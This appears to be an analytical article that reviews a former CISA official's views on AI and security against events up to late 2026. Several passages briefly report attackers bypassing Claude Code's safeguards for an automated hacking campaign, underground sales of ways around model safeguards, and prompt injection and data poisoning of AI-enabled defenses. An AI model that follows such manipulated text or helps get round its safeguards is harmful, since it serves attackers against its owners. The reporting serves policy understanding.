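The next week he briefed reporters at RSA. AI was discussed throughout the conference, but the prominent remarks on it from Homeland Security were by Mayorkas, who described the department's pilot projects and new AI advisory board, and by Easterly, who said AI could become one of the century's most powerful weapons. Goldstein's reported comments were about secure by design, which he wanted to leave attackers with only unknown classes of flaw to use. Cybersecurity Dive reported him saying that companies would still have to worry about security after that, but that it would be "a heck of a lot easier".

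AI makes that goal harder to reach. Deceptive inputs are a known class of attack that developers have no general way to eliminate. If using such inputs to extract data from a model counts as an intrusion, a company could follow every established secure-by-design practice and still be breached by a well-known method. Goldstein did not address this case in his reported remarks.

Later that month he gave an exit interview, reported in CyberScoop's *Departing top CISA official reflects on nearly four years*. He said he was proudest of CISA's understanding of risk, its work with industry, and secure by design. He listed the secure development and deployment of AI among the important work CISA still had to complete. He also said he had learned humility about predicting changes in technology and threats, though his example was Russia's war in Ukraine, not AI.

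### Did his views change?

The settings of Goldstein's remarks explain much of why he can seem to grow more cautious about AI over time. He was excited about AI in September 2023 and "bullish" in October, but at the Winter Summit he warned that defenders could throw away their lead. The podcast host had asked only about threats, and Goldstein added the benefits. Swalwell asked how CISA would use AI, and Goldstein answered mostly about uses. The summit took place just after Biden's order and CISA's roadmap, when securing AI systems had become an official task. Goldstein had also told the podcast audience to be thoughtful about the risks, and in the 2024 video summary he still recommends AI for defense.

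The dangers he described are a better candidate for a real change in his views. On the podcast, he talked about what people might do with AI, beginning with phishing. At the summit he also worried about the security of the AI systems themselves, and the exit interview suggests that he still did in May 2024. He may have come to see the problem differently, or he may only have been explaining a plan his agency had published in between. The 2024 evidence, an editors' summary and one paraphrased sentence, is too thin to decide. Others shared his concern about haste. In August 2024, two months after he left, officials from CISA and the Pentagon's research agency warned of a "rush to market" with AI products that nobody had fully checked for security weaknesses, according to Mitchell (2024), in *CISA, DARPA officials see cyber advantages among the risks*.

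## How have his claims held up since?

Two brief web searches found nothing that Goldstein has said publicly about AI since he joined Capital One, so his claims can only be checked against later events. The bank has adopted one of the uses of AI he recommended. Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter* (2026) introduces a free AI tool that searches source code for exploitable flaws, works out how an attacker could reach them and proposes fixes. The announcement does not name Goldstein and is not evidence of his views.

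### Finding vulnerabilities at scale

When Goldstein told Congress that AI would help CISA detect vulnerabilities at scale, the agency was about to test the idea. CISA's fact sheet *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* describes the trial that Biden's order required. The trial ran from late 2023 to early 2024, while Goldstein still headed the cybersecurity division. Lisa Einstein led it, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). CISA wanted to know whether detection products that use AI, including large language models, work better than products that don't.

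To finish in time, CISA kept the trial narrow. The task needed a clear and testable definition of accuracy, the AI had to fit into a service CISA already offered, and only products available by December 31, 2023 qualified. Staff concentrated on newer kinds of product, such as those built on language models. They tried the tools during security assessments of other agencies' networks and in a controlled environment. CISA's public summary does not name the products.

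CISA's findings were lukewarm. It completed its report on July 26, 2024, and the law firm Alston & Bird dates the public announcement to two days later. It concluded that AI was most useful as an addition to existing tools, not a replacement. In some cases analysts needed a lot of time to learn a new tool and might gain almost nothing from it. Some tools also behaved unpredictably, and staff had trouble working out why.

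The summary contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many real flaws the AI products found or how many false alarms they raised. It also has no findings on repairs, although Biden had asked for a trial of AI for both finding and fixing flaws. Because the tools had to fit an existing service, the trial probably revealed more about routine checks of agencies' networks than about the harder job of finding unknown flaws in code. The trial still counts against Goldstein's remark on the Forcepoint podcast that security products were already using AI in "meaningful, impactful ways", at least for vulnerability detection.

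AI has since become very good at the harder job. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found new vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Security in the age of agentic* (Johnson, 2026), an article by a Mastercard executive. Mythos could also exploit the flaws it found. It later proved able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber found similar flaws and could also use them in attacks. At a hearing in June 2026, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who by then chaired the House subcommittee that oversees CISA, said that finding a serious unknown flaw had until recently taken skilled researchers months, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's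 *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

Goldstein was right about what AI would be able to do, though the products CISA could get while he was there were not good enough to show it. He was less right about who would use those capabilities. He had been describing CISA's own plans, but Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA was not among the agencies that first received access to Mythos.

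His larger hope, that AI might deal with insecure code "at a real scale", also depends on repairs. In June 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said government networks still contained devices that had reached the end of their supported life, Smalley reported in *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*. If a model finds a flaw in such a device, there may be no patch, and the owner would have to isolate or replace it. That takes money and staff, which Goldstein's small school district lacked.

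### A fragile lead

Goldstein thought defenders had an advantage, but he said at the Winter Summit that they could lose it because adversaries would keep improving and defenders might install insecure AI systems. There is now evidence for both.

Goldstein's example of an AI-enabled attack in 2023 was a better phishing email. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese attackers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, its coding tool, and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, calls this the first known large-scale cyber campaign to run with minimal human involvement.

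The campaign shows that attackers had moved well beyond that, but it reveals little about the balance between attackers and defenders. Thirty is the number of targets, not of successful break-ins, and Anthropic caught the attackers, which counts in the defenders' favor. It could do so because they were using its servers, where its staff watch for abuse. Nobody can watch this way when an attacker runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a private machine. CNAS expects most AI-enabled attacks to be harder to see for this reason, and adds that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. If so, the government can't measure whether attackers or defenders are gaining more from AI, and Goldstein couldn't in 2023 either.

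CNAS thinks attackers will probably adopt AI agents faster than defenders, because they accept more risk and care less about collateral damage. This is close to Goldstein's point about adversaries without ethical limits. The argument is plausible because a bank that lets an AI agent change its live systems has to worry about an outage, while a criminal may not care if their agent crashes the bank's server.

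CSIS is more hopeful about defenders. It argues that AI could transform defense if organizations get early access to the best models, decide quickly which flaws matter and repair them. Anthropic and OpenAI at first limited their new models to trusted companies and parts of the government to give defenders a head start, but that head start may be short. At the June hearing, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said that other countries used to take 12 to 18 months to match American models and now took about four to six. CSIS also found that the best results from AI-enabled defense still came from pilots and controlled settings, and warned that attackers could outpace defenders until such tools were widely used.

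Criminals were also benefiting from AI. Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence testified that sellers on underground markets offered ways around AI models' safeguards for as little as $99 a month. She also described criminals producing zero-days. Two years earlier, Rob Joyce, the former National Security Agency official, had said that a wave of AI-developed zero-days had not arrived. Sandra Joyce's testimony doesn't establish how many of the criminals' zero-days involved AI, but it makes his reassurance seem out of date.

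The clearest numbers concern patching and come from Verizon's 2026 survey of breaches, which CISA officials cited, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. In 2025, organizations completely fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days. The figures predate Mythos, and AI may have had little to do with the decline, since a change in the kinds of flaws in the catalog could also lower the rate. But they show that defenders were getting slower at patching, where a fast attacker has most to gain.

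Goldstein's warning about insecure AI defenses has held up better than almost anything else he said about AI. CSIS reports that attackers have targeted AI-enabled defenses. They have used cleverly worded text to make these systems reveal confidential information or work against their owners, and have corrupted the data the systems rely on. Goldstein named no cases in 2023. The weakness was real, though it's still unclear how often attackers have exploited it.

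"Fragile" was a good description. Nobody has established whether defenders were ahead in 2023, or shown that they have fallen behind overall since.

### What cuts did to CISA's view of federal networks

Swalwell had asked Goldstein about a 25 percent budget cut, and in 2026 the White House proposed a cut close to that size. Axios reported that President Trump's budget for the next fiscal year would take as much as $707 million and up to 766 full-time jobs from CISA. The $707 million is about 23 percent of the $3.01 billion that Easterly had requested for fiscal year 2025. Congress decides CISA's funding, so the cut was only a proposal.

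CISA had already lost roughly a third of its workforce to buyouts and budget cuts between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than a thousand departures, including experts in AI security. These people had left their jobs, unlike employees furloughed for a few weeks during a government shutdown. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials.

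Goldstein specifically predicted that CISA would lose its view of federal networks. No public evidence shows that it has. In June 2026, CISA still required civilian agencies to let it scan their internet-facing systems and to confirm every quarter which addresses they had exposed. Around the same time, its staff could sort one large agency's vulnerabilities by urgency in some detail, which would have been hard to do without seeing into that agency's network.

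That is weak reassurance, because one agency may have supplied its own data, and a requirement to permit scanning does not mean that enough analysts remain to read the results. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a loss of visibility, because only CISA knows how much it can see, and its leaders have little reason to disclose a gap.

The evidence that CISA's dealings with companies have suffered is better. An industry source told Axios that firms no longer knew who at CISA to share threat information with, and that CISA employees seemed less free to work with industry or other agencies. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in President Obama's White House, said that CISA lacked the "bench strength" to advise policymakers as it once would have. The industry source is anonymous, and Daniel is a former official with a view to defend. Axios also noted that even before the cuts,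 some experts had doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure.

CISA's leaders seem to have concluded that they needed more people. Andersen told staff in spring 2026 that the agency would hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. In October, the agency set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities while it rebuilt after the cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

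Goldstein's claim that a budget cut would be "catastrophic" remains unproven. Gimenez, who had doubted that every budget cut is a catastrophe, could point out that CISA kept issuing orders and monitoring agencies with a third fewer people. Goldstein could reply that the damage from a missed intrusion is often discovered much later, as it was with SolarWinds.

### CISA's place in AI security

Goldstein assumed that CISA would have a central role in AI security, though he never predicted it outright. He relied on that assumption at the Winter Summit, when he presented the agency's tasks under Biden's order, and again as he left CISA, when he listed the secure development and deployment of AI among its unfinished work.

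Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The immediate effect on CISA was limited because the agency had already finished its one-time tasks under the order, the last being the July 2024 report on vulnerability detection. But it lost the formal basis for recurring work, such as the yearly assessments of AI risk in each critical sector. Secure by design survived in name. CSIS notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "secure-by-design, robust, and resilient AI systems".

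Other plans moved slowly. In 2025 the White House ordered the creation of a center for companies and government to share intelligence about AI security. In February 2026 Andersen reported only an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

Then, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave CISA several tasks again. They are set out in the Federal Register:

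| Task | Who leads | CISA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and guidance to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issues them |
| Access to security tools, sometimes including the most capable models, for agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals | Homeland Security, through CISA | Arranges it |
| A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | Gives advice |
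| Deciding which models have such strong hacking abilities that they count as "covered frontier models" | Director of the National Security Agency | Gives advice |
| A voluntary scheme for government access to those models, up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA | Helps design it |

Andersen told a conference that anyone who searched for CISA's name would "see us all over that executive order". The name does appear often, but CISA leads mainly where it already had authority, over civilian agencies, or where it offers optional help. Treasury and the National Security Agency lead the two newest jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing funds, so it's unclear how the government will pay for the clearinghouse or the expanded tools.

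CISA carried out its clearest task within about a week. On June 10, CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which builds on the 2021 directive behind its catalog of exploited flaws. Agencies must now rank each vulnerability by four questions: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether attackers have already broken in. At the large agency that CISA examined, about 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade.

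CISA justified the directive partly on the grounds that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack on unpatched systems. The directive fits Goldstein's approach well because it uses CISA's strongest power to tell agencies what to repair first. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet three-day deadlines, which he expected to be frequent. The directive addresses only attackers' use of AI. It sets no security standard for the AI products that agencies buy, the part of the problem Goldstein had said needed greater scrutiny.

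The vulnerability clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, followed in July. Companies, open-source projects and government offices send it flaws, many of them discovered by AI. Its staff check that the flaws are real and keep teams from duplicating work, and engineers from industry and government then decide what to fix first. Officials planned to use Mythos in the search, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle is the closest effort yet to the large-scale search and repair that Goldstein had hoped for, but Treasury leads it, with CISA in support. Axios had described the plan in May as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying exploitable flaws and warning people about them. The White House (2026) announcement of Gold Eagle quoted three cabinet secretaries and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross,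 but nobody from CISA.

CISA's role shrank further in the autumn. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on October 4 Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its job includes coordinating the government's work with infrastructure operators and AI companies, which is much of what CISA had promised to do in its 2023 roadmap. Yet Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day clock, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s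 AI task force gets to work*.

In early November, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, though CISA's staff may be contributing out of public view. Experts interviewed in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Other outsiders also proposed a larger role for the agency. CSIS wanted it to lead the design of a national system for tracking breaches, and *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposed making it the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centers.

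CISA was poorly placed to argue for a bigger role. *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director at any point in Trump's second term, and that his latest nominee, a cybersecurity executive at the software company Palantir, could find it hard to win confirmation. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reported on November 19 that Cairncross was also leaving, after clashing with other officials over AI security.

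The administration has given no known public reason for leaving CISA out of the task force. The closest thing to an explanation came earlier, in May, when a person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. If that is the reason, CISA's reduced role has little to do with how well it understood AI.
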